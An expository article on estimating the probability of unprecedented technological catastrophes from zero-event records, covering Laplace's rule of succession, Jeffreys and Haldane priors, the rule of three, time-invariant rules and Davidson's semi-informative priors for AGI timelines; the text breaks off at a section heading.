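# Estimating the Risk of Technological Catastrophes That Have Never Happened

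## What a base rate says when nothing has happened yet

People often estimate the probability of an event by counting how often it has happened before. Insurers price house fires this way, and hospitals judge a surgical procedure partly by its past complications. This method is harder to apply to catastrophes that have never happened, because there is nothing to count. No technology has yet ended human civilisation, and a machine that has not been built has no accident record. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to permit, delay or guard against a new technology, usually before any record exists.

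Researchers have still put numbers on such risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020) collects 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard that threaten civilisation or humanity's survival. Beard, Rowe and Fox concluded in it that no single method was best, and that researchers still often cite badly made estimates when sounder ones exist. Much of the disagreement is about how much past frequency should guide an estimate when the technology is new.

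### Counting comparable cases

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases, and it gives a starting estimate for the next case. If 12 of the last 60 morning trains on a commuter line left late, the base rate of lateness is 20%, and a passenger who knows nothing else about tomorrow's train can use that as a starting estimate. Each departure is a trial, meaning one opportunity for the event to happen. A trial can also be a year, a flight or an invention, and the base rate depends on which one is used. An airline that had one crash in ten years, over a million flights, has a crash rate of one in ten per year or one in a million per flight.

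The 60 trains are the passenger's reference class, the set of past cases she treats as comparable to this one. She could have counted only Mondays, or only snowy days, and reached a different figure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), Alan Hájek considers his own chance of living to 80. He is male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs across most of these groups. He cannot tell from the frequencies alone which group he should use.

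Putting all the trials into one fraction also requires exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the trials carries no information, so that past and future trials count alike. Tosses of a drawing pin come close to this, since shuffling the list of results loses nothing useful, but the order of driving lessons matters. A learner who stalled in each of her first ten lessons and in none of the next ten is less likely to stall in her next lesson than one who did the reverse, though both stalled in ten lessons out of twenty. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable must reason as if every trial had the same fixed but unknown chance. The number of trials and the number of occurrences are then all the useful information in the record. Costa (2025), in *From exchangeability to rational belief*, treats the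 assumption as a sensible default for someone who knows of no causal or temporal structure, and adds that time order, causes and context often break it. The invention of a technology clearly breaks it, since the accidents that might come after could not have happened in the years before.

An estimate also depends on what people believe before they look at the record. Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probability, which is tied to the observed frequency of events, from Bayesian probability, which is a degree of belief that people revise as they get new information. A Bayesian has to start with such a belief, called a prior. Someone new to a town bases her prior about its trains on trains elsewhere, then revises it over her first weeks of commuting. After a thousand departures, her original prior hardly matters. In the study of existential risk, where evidence is thin, Beard and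 colleagues call priors "disproportionately important".

### A count of zero

The simplest way to estimate an event's probability from a record is to divide the number of times it occurred by the number of trials. The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* describes this estimate as generally reliable when the event has occurred fairly often and the world does not change too much, and as less reliable the fewer times the event has occurred. If the event has never occurred, the estimate is zero, whether there have been three trials or three million.

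In ordinary life, people don't take a count of zero to mean a probability of zero. John D. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, imagines an observer who has looked at thousands of dogs and never seen one with two tails. If she estimates the probability as zero, the first two-tailed dog she sees will prove her wrong. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, list more practical cases, including a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that has never had a fatality. They write that a zero count is evidence of a low probability but does not imply a probability of zero.

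One of their examples shows how weak the evidence from a clean record can be. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, which causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a serious reaction, so the observed frequency is zero. Yet if the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, the chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients would be 0.9985 to the power of 167, or about 78%. So a clean report was likely even if the new agent was no safer. More generally, a record of n trials can only show a frequency of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and the probabilities that matter for a catastrophe often lie between 0 and 1/n.

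Rounding a tiny probability down to zero can be seriously misleading. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects roughly one newborn in 250,000, and the authors put the test's chance of detecting a true case at 99.9%. Because the record contained no false positives, the plain estimate of the false-positive rate was zero, which would make Casey's diagnosis certain. The authors instead consulted medical experts and started from a prior centred on one false positive per thousand healthy babies. The 13,000 correct negatives lowered that estimate to one in 14,000, which put the probability that Casey had the disorder at about 5%, so her result was probably a false alarm.

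### Why a probability of zero cannot be revised

The problem is worse when someone adopts zero as a degree of belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, is P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. If P(H) is zero, P(H | E) is also zero, however strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis.

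Unlike zero, a very small probability can rise with evidence. Suppose a person gives a claim one chance in a million, then sees evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Her probability rises to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about one half. If she had started at zero, her probability would still be zero. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, gives the example of a drunk who claims that he can predict coin flips. A listener who thinks this is completely impossible will still think so after any number of correct predictions.

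The British statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign zero probability only to what logic excludes. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), Lindley suggested that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". If the evidence is the event itself, someone who gave the event no chance also has a zero in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the formula is undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore states the rule for updating with the condition that the evidence had a positive probability beforehand.

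A plain frequency is not stuck in quite this way, since 0/n becomes 1/(n+1) when the event occurs. But near misses, laboratory results and sound arguments don't change the count, so the estimate stays at zero until the first catastrophe, when it is too late to prevent it.

Cromwell's rule is also weaker than it may look. Philosophers call the corresponding requirement regularity: anything possible must get a positive probability. Critics object that it leads to wrong judgments about who is rational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who is 99.9% sure that a particular sentence rules the universe could count as rational, while someone who gives the idea no chance would count as irrational. A more serious limit for estimating risk is that the rule excludes zero without supplying another number, so one in ten and one in a trillion both satisfy it. Statisticians have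 devised formulas that supply a number, of which Laplace's rule of succession is the best known, but each depends on its own assumptions.

### Three meanings of "it has never happened"

"Nothing has happened yet" covers situations that call for different treatment. The most familiar is a known kind of event that has not occurred in any trial so far, such as a fatality on an airline that has never had one. Another example is a single vote deciding a United States presidential election. *Estimating the probability of events that have never occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) estimates the chance of that. Gelman (2005) later explained that there have been only some 50 elections, too few for a direct count, and that earlier scholars had often relied on theoretical models alone. He and his colleagues argued that forecasting models let statisticians use real data even for an event that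 has never occurred. Other analysts work from smaller events of the same kind. Some, as Beard and colleagues describe, take the recorded death tolls of past attacks with biological weapons, assume a mathematical shape for their distribution, and calculate the chance of a far larger toll.

When people can describe a catastrophe but the technology that could cause it does not exist, there have been no trials, so the observed frequency is 0/0, which is undefined. Hájek gives a parallel example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin that nobody ever tosses. Anyone who defines probability as observed frequency has to accept that this coin has no probability of landing heads, even though a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. People can easily mistake such a case for a zero count by treating every past year as a trial. No powered aeroplane crashed fatally in the centuries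 before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, but that record gave no information about how safe aeroplanes would be. The absence of nuclear weapons accidents before 1945 was equally uninformative.

Even forecasters who follow Cromwell's rule cannot assign a probability to a specific kind of event that nobody has thought of. They can only reserve some probability for "something else". The amount can sometimes be estimated from data. In *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, the engineer Alon Orlitsky described problems in which a sample contains many different kinds of item, such as the words of a long text. Statisticians can then estimate the chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen. He distinguished these problems from a yes-or-no event such as nuclear war in the coming year, which he thought impossible to predict.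 The computer scientists Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf had debated that event, and by Orlitsky's account they agreed that the risk was too high but not on whether the event had a probability at all.

A single danger can pass through all of these situations. Someone first thinks of it, then someone builds the technology, and years without a disaster count as trials only once the technology exists.

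### Arrival and harm

Estimates for a future technology often conflate whether anyone will build it with whether it will cause a catastrophe once built. The probability of a catastrophe by some date is the chance that the technology arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes a catastrophe by that date. A 50% chance of arrival and a 2% chance of catastrophe after arrival give 1%, and so do the same figures swapped. But once the technology is built, the estimate rises to 2% in the first case and 50% in the second, if nothing else has changed.

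The two numbers also depend on different evidence. Each failed attempt to build a machine is a real trial of whether it will arrive, so a long run of failures is a true count of zero arrivals. But those failures may provide little or no evidence about whether the machine would cause harm once built. Someone can therefore be right to doubt that a technology is near but still be wrong to conclude from this that it would be safe.

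Even when an estimate is split into steps, the probability of each step can be hard to estimate. Beard and colleagues discuss research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Several analysts combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure to estimate how likely this research was to start a pandemic. Two of their estimates, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and the other by Fouchier, differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both came from the same simple model.

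At most one of those estimates can be near the truth, and the absence of a pandemic so far would not show which. Forecasters are usually tested on calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and actual frequencies. For example, it should rain on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. A single catastrophe, or its absence, can't be used to test calibration, but a collection of forecasts might be. If forecasters gave a 1% chance to each of a hundred separate technological developments and ten of them happened, the forecasts were probably too low, provided that the collection also includes the developments that never happened. Critics suspect that forecasters who anchor on base rates underestimate new technologies in this way, because they start from a past frequency and adjust it only a little in response to arguments about the case at hand.

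## The rule of succession and other estimators for a zero count

Most formulas that give a positive estimate for a zero count combine the record with a prior. The oldest comes from an eighteenth-century argument about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

### The sunrise problem

David Hume wrote in 1739 that a person who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would seem ridiculous, although our belief in it rests only on experience. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how Richard Price, a minister and philosopher, disputed this in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, which Price published in 1763, after Bayes's death. Price imagined a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun set for the first time and does not know whether it will return. After one return, Price gave odds of 3 to 1 that another return was more likely than not. After a million returns,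 he put those odds at 2^1,000,000 to 1.

Price had calculated how sure one can be that the chance of a sunrise exceeds one half. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance itself. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. The sun's failure to rise is therefore an event with a zero count in 1,826,213 trials, and Laplace's estimate of its chance on the next trial is one in 1,826,215.

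Later writers ridiculed this figure, often without quoting Laplace's next remark, that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. Price had similarly warned that his deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". Zabell therefore reads the calculation as giving only the probability based on repetition. Someone who also knows some astronomy should use that knowledge.

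### Deriving Laplace's rule

Suppose that the event has the same unknown chance p on every trial and that, given p, the trials are independent. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any outcomes, an assumption called the uniform prior. It gives a 10% probability to p lying between 0 and 0.1, and the same probability to p lying between 0.9 and 1.

If the chance is p, a particular sequence of n trials with s occurrences has the probability p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). By Bayes' rule, the belief after seeing the record (the posterior) is proportional to the prior multiplied by this expression. Because the prior is flat, the posterior has exactly the shape of the expression, and dividing by the total area under the curve makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average value of p under this posterior:

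∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For whole numbers a and b, a standard result gives ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, where a! means a × (a − 1) × … × 1. The upper integral is then (s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)!, and the lower one is s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!. Nearly everything cancels when one divides them, which leaves

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

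This is the rule of succession. For a zero count it gives 1/(n + 2).

The rule is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. When the real count is zero, the imaginary occurrence is the whole numerator. With no trials at all, the rule gives a probability of one half, and critics have attacked this starting point most. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked whether people who know no Arabic should give every statement in Arabic an even chance of being true. For a catastrophe, if each year counts as a trial, the rule gives even odds of disaster in the first year.

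The rule also holds when the number of trials is limited. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered an urn with a limited number of black and white balls, and treated every possible number of black balls as equally likely. He found that if someone draws m balls without putting any back, and all are black, the chance that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn held. Zabell found that two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had reached the same result in 1799. So the rule can still apply when people will use a technology for only a limited number of years.

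### Jeffreys, Haldane and the beta family

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), one of the beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying it by the probability of the record adds s to the first exponent and n − s to the second. The posterior is therefore Beta(a + s, b + n − s), and its average is (s + a)/(n + a + b). So a and b work like counts of imaginary trials with and without the event, though they need not be whole numbers.

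Harold Jeffreys wanted a way to choose priors that gives consistent answers however one expresses the unknown quantity. Flat priors don't do this, because a prior that is flat over the chance p is not flat over the odds p/(1 − p). For yes-or-no trials, Jeffreys's method gives the prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. The resulting estimate is (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), or 0.5/(n + 1) for a zero count.

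The Haldane prior, named after the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane, is Beta(0, 0). It adds no imaginary trials, so the estimate is the plain frequency s/n, which is zero for a zero count. Strictly, this zero is only the limit of a/(n + a + b) as a and b shrink to 0, because Bayes' rule gives no usable posterior when this prior is combined with a zero count. The prior's density rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. A record with at least one occurrence and one non-occurrence makes the area finite, but a zero count leaves the area near 0 infinite. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out the same failure in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*.

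These priors give similar estimates when an event has occurred a fair number of times. If it happened in 20 of 80 years, Laplace's rule gives 25.6% for the next year, the Jeffreys prior 25.3% and the Haldane prior 25%. For a zero count, the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates both shrink as the record grows, but Laplace's remains about twice as large. That matters for catastrophes because a risk that is twice as large justifies roughly twice the spending on prevention.

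Statisticians have not agreed on a default method. In *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote the statistician Bradley Efron, who called Bayesian inference without prior information "the most important unresolved problem in statistical inference". They propose giving up ordinary probabilities for such inference, and argue that their solution to the sunrise problem is better than those of Laplace and Jeffreys.

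The estimate also depends on how many outcomes the analyst distinguishes. *A Natural Law of Succession* gives the general form of Laplace's rule for k possible outcomes, (n_i + 1)/(n + k), where n_i is the number of times outcome i has occurred in n observations. After 80 years without a catastrophe, an analyst who distinguishes only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets 1/82, or 1.2%, for the next year. If she instead lists nine kinds of catastrophe and "none", she gets 1/90 for each kind, or 10% for all nine together, from the same record. The second estimate is higher because she gave all ten outcomes equal probability at the start, which assumes a 90% chance of some catastrophe in the first year.

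### The rule of three

Medical researchers often have to interpret a trial in which nobody had a particular side effect. Many of them use a formula that needs no prior. If the true chance is p, then n trials all pass without the event with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the value of p at which this falls to 5%, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it this way as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If the true chance were above 3/n, a record this long with no events would occur less than about 5% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method gives an upper limit at or above the true chance over repeated use. It isn't the probability that p lies below the limit in this particular case, which would require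 a prior.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk and does not favour any value between 0 and 3/n as an estimate. The bound also depends on the confidence level the researcher picks. It equals −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted error rate, so it is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 0.7/n at 50%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose the level, because 95% may not suit a small early study. If one record is used to set bounds for k different dangers at once, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* replaces α with α/k. For ten dangers at 95% confidence, each bound rises from 3/n to 5.3/n.

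Treating the bound as an estimate can make an event look more common than it is, as happens in drug regulation. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to some side effects discovered only after a drug is on sale. If a company tested its drug on 300 people, the rule gives 1% for any reaction that none of them had, even one that affects one patient in a million.

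A zero count is also only as reliable as the search behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, reserves the rule for samples of more than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. The collapse of civilisation would be obvious, but people can overlook or conceal the smaller accidents that might come before it.

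One can also turn the formula around to find how long a clean record must be to support a claim of safety. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the required number of event-free trials as ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the largest tolerable chance of the event per trial. Supporting a claim that the yearly chance is below 1% takes 299 event-free years, and supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Even a technology that meets the 1% limit will often fail to show it. If the true yearly chance is 0.5%, the probability of 299 event-free years is only about 22%.

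### Eighty years without the event

Suppose that a technology has existed for 80 years without causing a catastrophe, and take each year as a trial.

| Method | Formula for a zero count | Result for next year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 1/(n + 2) | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.5/(n + 1) | 0.6% |
| Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0) | 0, as a limit | 0 |
| Rule of three | 3/n | at most 3.75% |

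The rule of three is nearly compatible with Laplace's rule. With a uniform prior and 80 years without a catastrophe, the posterior density for the yearly chance falls steadily from its peak at zero. Half of the probability lies below 0.85% and 95% lies below 3.6%, while the average, which is Laplace's estimate, is 1.2%. The rule of three uses a different argument to reach 3.75%, close to the 95% limit. Quoting 3.75% as the chance for next year therefore means using a value far out in the tail, roughly triple Laplace's estimate.

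People who think about catastrophes usually care about more than one year. One might compound 1.2% a year over the next century, which gives a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. This is too high by Laplace's own method, because each further clean year would lower the estimate for the year after it. The chance that the next trial passes without the event is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, there are now n + 1 clean trials, and the chance for the one after is (n + 2)/(n + 3). For m further trials the product is

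(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

since each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one occurrence in the next m trials:

m / (n + m + 1).

For n = 80 and m = 100, this is 100/181, or 55%. So someone who starts from a uniform prior and sees 80 years without a catastrophe should still think one is more likely than not in the next hundred years. With the Jeffreys prior, the figure is about 33%.

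More generally, the formula gives exactly one half when m = n + 1, so a clean record of any length has about an even chance of ending within the same length of time again. Someone using Laplace's rule would need almost 10,000 clean years to bring the chance of a catastrophe in the next century below 1%.

Much of the 55% comes from the prior. Before the first year, when n = 0, the formula gives a probability of 100/101 for the first century, so a uniform prior over the yearly chance implies that a catastrophe within a hundred years is nearly certain. The 80 years without a catastrophe lowered the figure for a century from 99% to 55%. Someone who would have rejected the 99% at the start has no reason to accept the 55%, but she needs to state a different prior, because the record alone is too short to give a small number.

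The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan saw that Laplace's rule gives little reason to expect a long unbroken run. If someone has examined 100 cases, all of the same kind, and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest being of that kind. Zabell calculates from Laplace's data that the probability of the sun rising every day for the next 4,000 years is only 0.56. De Morgan accepted such results as rational, but called these probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise. Applied to catastrophes, his remark would make 55% a maximum, but only if the other knowledge is reassuring. What people know about a new technology can also be alarming.

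### Giving some weight to "never"

Jeffreys found the low confidence in long runs unacceptable, writing that it "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". The problem is that the uniform prior gives zero probability to p = 0. This breaks Cromwell's rule because it rules out "this event can never happen", however long the event goes without happening. Zabell similarly argues that giving a general law zero prior probability is not neutral, because it means being certain that the law is false.

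Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, describe a remedy that Haldane published in 1932. It is separate from the Haldane prior, despite the name. He gave some prior probability to "never" and spread the rest evenly over all values of p. Suppose that each part gets one half. If the event can never happen, a clean record of n trials was certain. If p is uniform, the probability of a clean record is ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1). The record therefore favours "never" by a factor of n + 1, and the probability of "never" rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2). The event happens on the next trial only if "never" is false, which has probability 1/(n + 2), and if the trial then goes badly, which by Laplace's rule also has probability 1/(n + 2). Multiplying these gives

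1 / (n + 2)².

After 80 years without a catastrophe, this estimate is about 0.015% for the next year and 0.7% for the next hundred years. Laplace's rule gave 55% for the same hundred years, based on the same record.

The initial probability of "never" need not be one half. If someone initially gives "never" only a 10% chance, 80 years without a catastrophe raise it to 90%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next century is then 5.5%. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that Jeffreys suggested setting aside part of the prior for the extreme cases.

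How reasonable this is depends on what "never" could mean. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of the Goldbach conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception, and it may well be true. A catastrophe could likewise be impossible if the laws of physics rule out the feared mechanism. A yearly chance of exactly zero is much harder to believe when the danger is human error or deliberate misuse. But a chance of one in a billion would have almost the same effect on the calculation, so a sceptic only has to defend the prior weight she gives to "practically never".

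### Two seismologists and the length of a trial

So far each year has been a trial, but nothing in the world requires this. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with two imaginary seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. The local architects ask for the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as a single trial. Laplace's rule gives her a chance of 1/3 for an earthquake, so she answers 2/3. Her assistant Byron counts ten yearly trials and multiplies:

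11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%.

The rule of succession can give different estimates from the same data, depending on how the data are divided into trials. If someone divides a decade without a catastrophe into N trials, the estimated chance of another such decade is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which falls towards one half as N grows.

The difference comes from their priors, which are different beliefs even though both look like ignorance. Ada's prior was uniform over the chance per decade, so before looking at the record she gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron's was uniform over the chance per year, so he gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11.

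The choice of unit matters less when the record is long compared with the forecast. After 80 years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 1.22% chance of one in the next year with yearly trials and 1.23% with monthly trials. The choice can matter a good deal when the record is short or the forecast is long, and both are usually true for new technologies.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the arbitrary unit by letting the trials become infinitely short, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. Suppose that the event has not happened during a time T, and divide T into N equal slices. A further period t contains N × t/T slices of the same length. By Laplace's rule, the chance that all of them pass without the event is

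(N + 1) / (N + N × t/T + 1).

Dividing the top and bottom by N, and letting N grow without limit, gives 1/(1 + t/T), which is the same as

T / (T + t).

This time-invariant rule depends only on the ratio of the two periods. For the seismologists it gives one half. After 80 years without an event, the chance of none in the next hundred is 80/180, or 44%. The chance of at least one is therefore 56%, almost the same as with yearly trials.

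Sevilla and Erdil also tried to derive a rule from a rate of occurrence λ, with a prior proportional to 1/λ, which is the same whether time is measured in years or days. The rule works once the event has occurred, but for a zero count it fails much as the Haldane prior does, giving the "absurd result" that the event will certainly not happen. They fix this by adding one virtual occurrence, which again gives T/(T + t). Another derivation considers only histories in which the event stays absent for k steps and then occurs, and weights each in proportion to 1/k². It gives the same formula but assumes that the event will happen eventually, an assumption they note all rules of succession share.

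Sevilla and Erdil's main caveat is that the rule makes an event look too probable when the record is short and there is good reason to think the event should take a long time. This happens because the virtual occurrence makes low rates artificially unlikely. If people have used a technology safely for two years, the formula gives it a 2/52 chance of getting through the next fifty without a catastrophe, and therefore a 96% chance of disaster, even if the technology is plainly harmless. When the record is much shorter than the forecast, Sevilla and Erdil advise against using the rule and recommend choosing a prior from background information, for instance by setting the first-trial probability directly.

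### When past and future trials are not alike

All these formulas treat the trials as exchangeable, and they can give well-known absurd results when the trials are not. By Laplace's rule, a ten-year-old child has an 11/12 chance of living another year, and an 80-year-old man has an 81/82 chance. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives this as an example where the rule does not apply, because we have prior knowledge and the trials are not independent. The risk of dying changes with age, so the man's 80 years of survival do not make him safer than the child.

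The yearly risk from a technology can fall as engineers learn from small accidents. It can also rise as the technology spreads to more users, becomes more powerful or comes under the control of less careful people. An empty record cannot show which is happening, because every year in it has zero catastrophes.

Observations can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict them equally well, a difficulty that the philosopher Karl Popper raised and Martin and colleagues retell. Suppose that all observations of swans take place in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and another is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, where they are white. Both predict every white swan that the observers see, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of each by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at its prior value. Similarly, "it will never happen" and "it will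 happen in the 81st year" both fit a record of 80 years without a catastrophe perfectly, and more clean years help to separate them only once the 81st has passed. In practice people dismiss the second hypothesis because nothing singles out that year, but an important change about to happen in the technology would single it out.

Exchangeability is not sufficient for Laplace's rule either. Suppose a box holds six fuses, exactly one of which is faulty, and a technician tests them in random order, which makes the tests exchangeable. If the first five fuses work, the sixth must be faulty, but Laplace's rule puts the chance of that at only 1/7. The rule gives the wrong answer because the technician knew how many fuses were faulty, whereas Laplace treated every number as equally likely. De Finetti derived a more general rule of succession that covers such cases, in which each success makes the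 next one less likely.

Analysts can sometimes make trials more alike by counting use instead of years, which can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the use of a technology has doubled every decade for eight decades without a catastrophe, and will double again in the next. The time-invariant rule applied to years gives an 11% chance (10/90) of a catastrophe in the coming decade. If the risk depends on the amount of use, and the first decade counts as 1 unit, the eight decades total 255 units and the next will add 256. The rule then gives a 50% chance, because the coming decade holds about as much exposure as the whole of the past. The count of catastrophes is zero by either measure, so the choice between them depends on what causes the catastrophe.

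## Priors set by judgement for things not yet achieved

Forecasters need to choose a prior carefully when the record is too short to outweigh it. The fullest attempt to do this for something never achieved is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson estimated the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

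Davidson deliberately left out almost everything people know about AI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Since then she has learned only the yearly figures for research effort and computing power, and that AGI does not yet exist. He asked how likely she should think AGI is, and meant the answer as a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower.

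### What Laplace's rule implies about 1957

By Laplace's rule, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of achieving it is 1/66 in the next year and 20% over the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejected the 20% figure because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Sixty-four years without success only partly correct this excess optimism, so the 20% is too high as well.

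His everyday example is a month-old building. Laplace's rule gives it roughly an even chance of coming down within the next month, although most buildings last much longer.

One reader defended Laplace's rule in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post introducing his work. Davidson agreed that the optimism before the Dartmouth conference was some reason to start with a high probability. But he still thought a 50% chance in a year was far too high, because even his best examples of quick and dramatic technical progress had taken more than 50 years on average.

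### Four inputs and one formula

Davidson kept the beta family of priors, to which Laplace's and Jeffreys's both belong, but made four choices explicit:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imaginary successes in the prior, and it controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule sets it at 1.
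- The start time is the date from which failures count. Failures before it carry little information about later chances.
- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

The formula follows from the imaginary trials. If v of them are successes, and successes make up a fraction f of the total, there must be v/f imaginary trials. After n real failures there are still v successes, now out of v/f + n trials. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore v/(v/f + n), or

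1 / (1/f + n/v).

The term 1/f measures how hard the task looked at the start, and n/v measures how much harder the failures have made it look. With f = 1/2 and v = 1, the formula becomes Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

Suppose that f is 1/100 and that 100 years of work then fail. The estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, and only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found both extremes unreasonable. If the true yearly chance is 1/100, a century of failure has a probability of about 37%, so it is mildly surprising and should lower the estimate somewhat. A very low v would suit someone who thought the task either very easy or very hard, and a very high v would suit someone who had many close precedents. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1.

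With v = 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

With f = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. Before any trials, the formula gives an even chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials. Choosing f = 1/300 therefore means assuming that, as of 1956, AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

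### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose f by looking at four reference classes and asking what yearly chance each would suggest.

| Reference class | Suggested f per year | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
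| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list includes only successes, it makes research look faster and more reliable than it is, so he lowered his cautious estimate to one that gives AGI a 25% chance within a century of effort. The limit of 1/130 assumes that only two developments in history have been transformative enough to compare with AGI, and that such developments become more likely when technology is advancing faster. For the last class he used data from AI Impacts, a research group, on how long mathematicians took to settle well-known conjectures.

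He considered the class with the best data the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building a general-purpose machine. He called all four arguments fairly weak, settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and took 1/300 as his central value. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Tripling his central value gives a probability of 8.9% by 2036, and dividing it by three gives 1.6%, a more than fivefold difference from this disagreement alone.

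### How little the failures contribute

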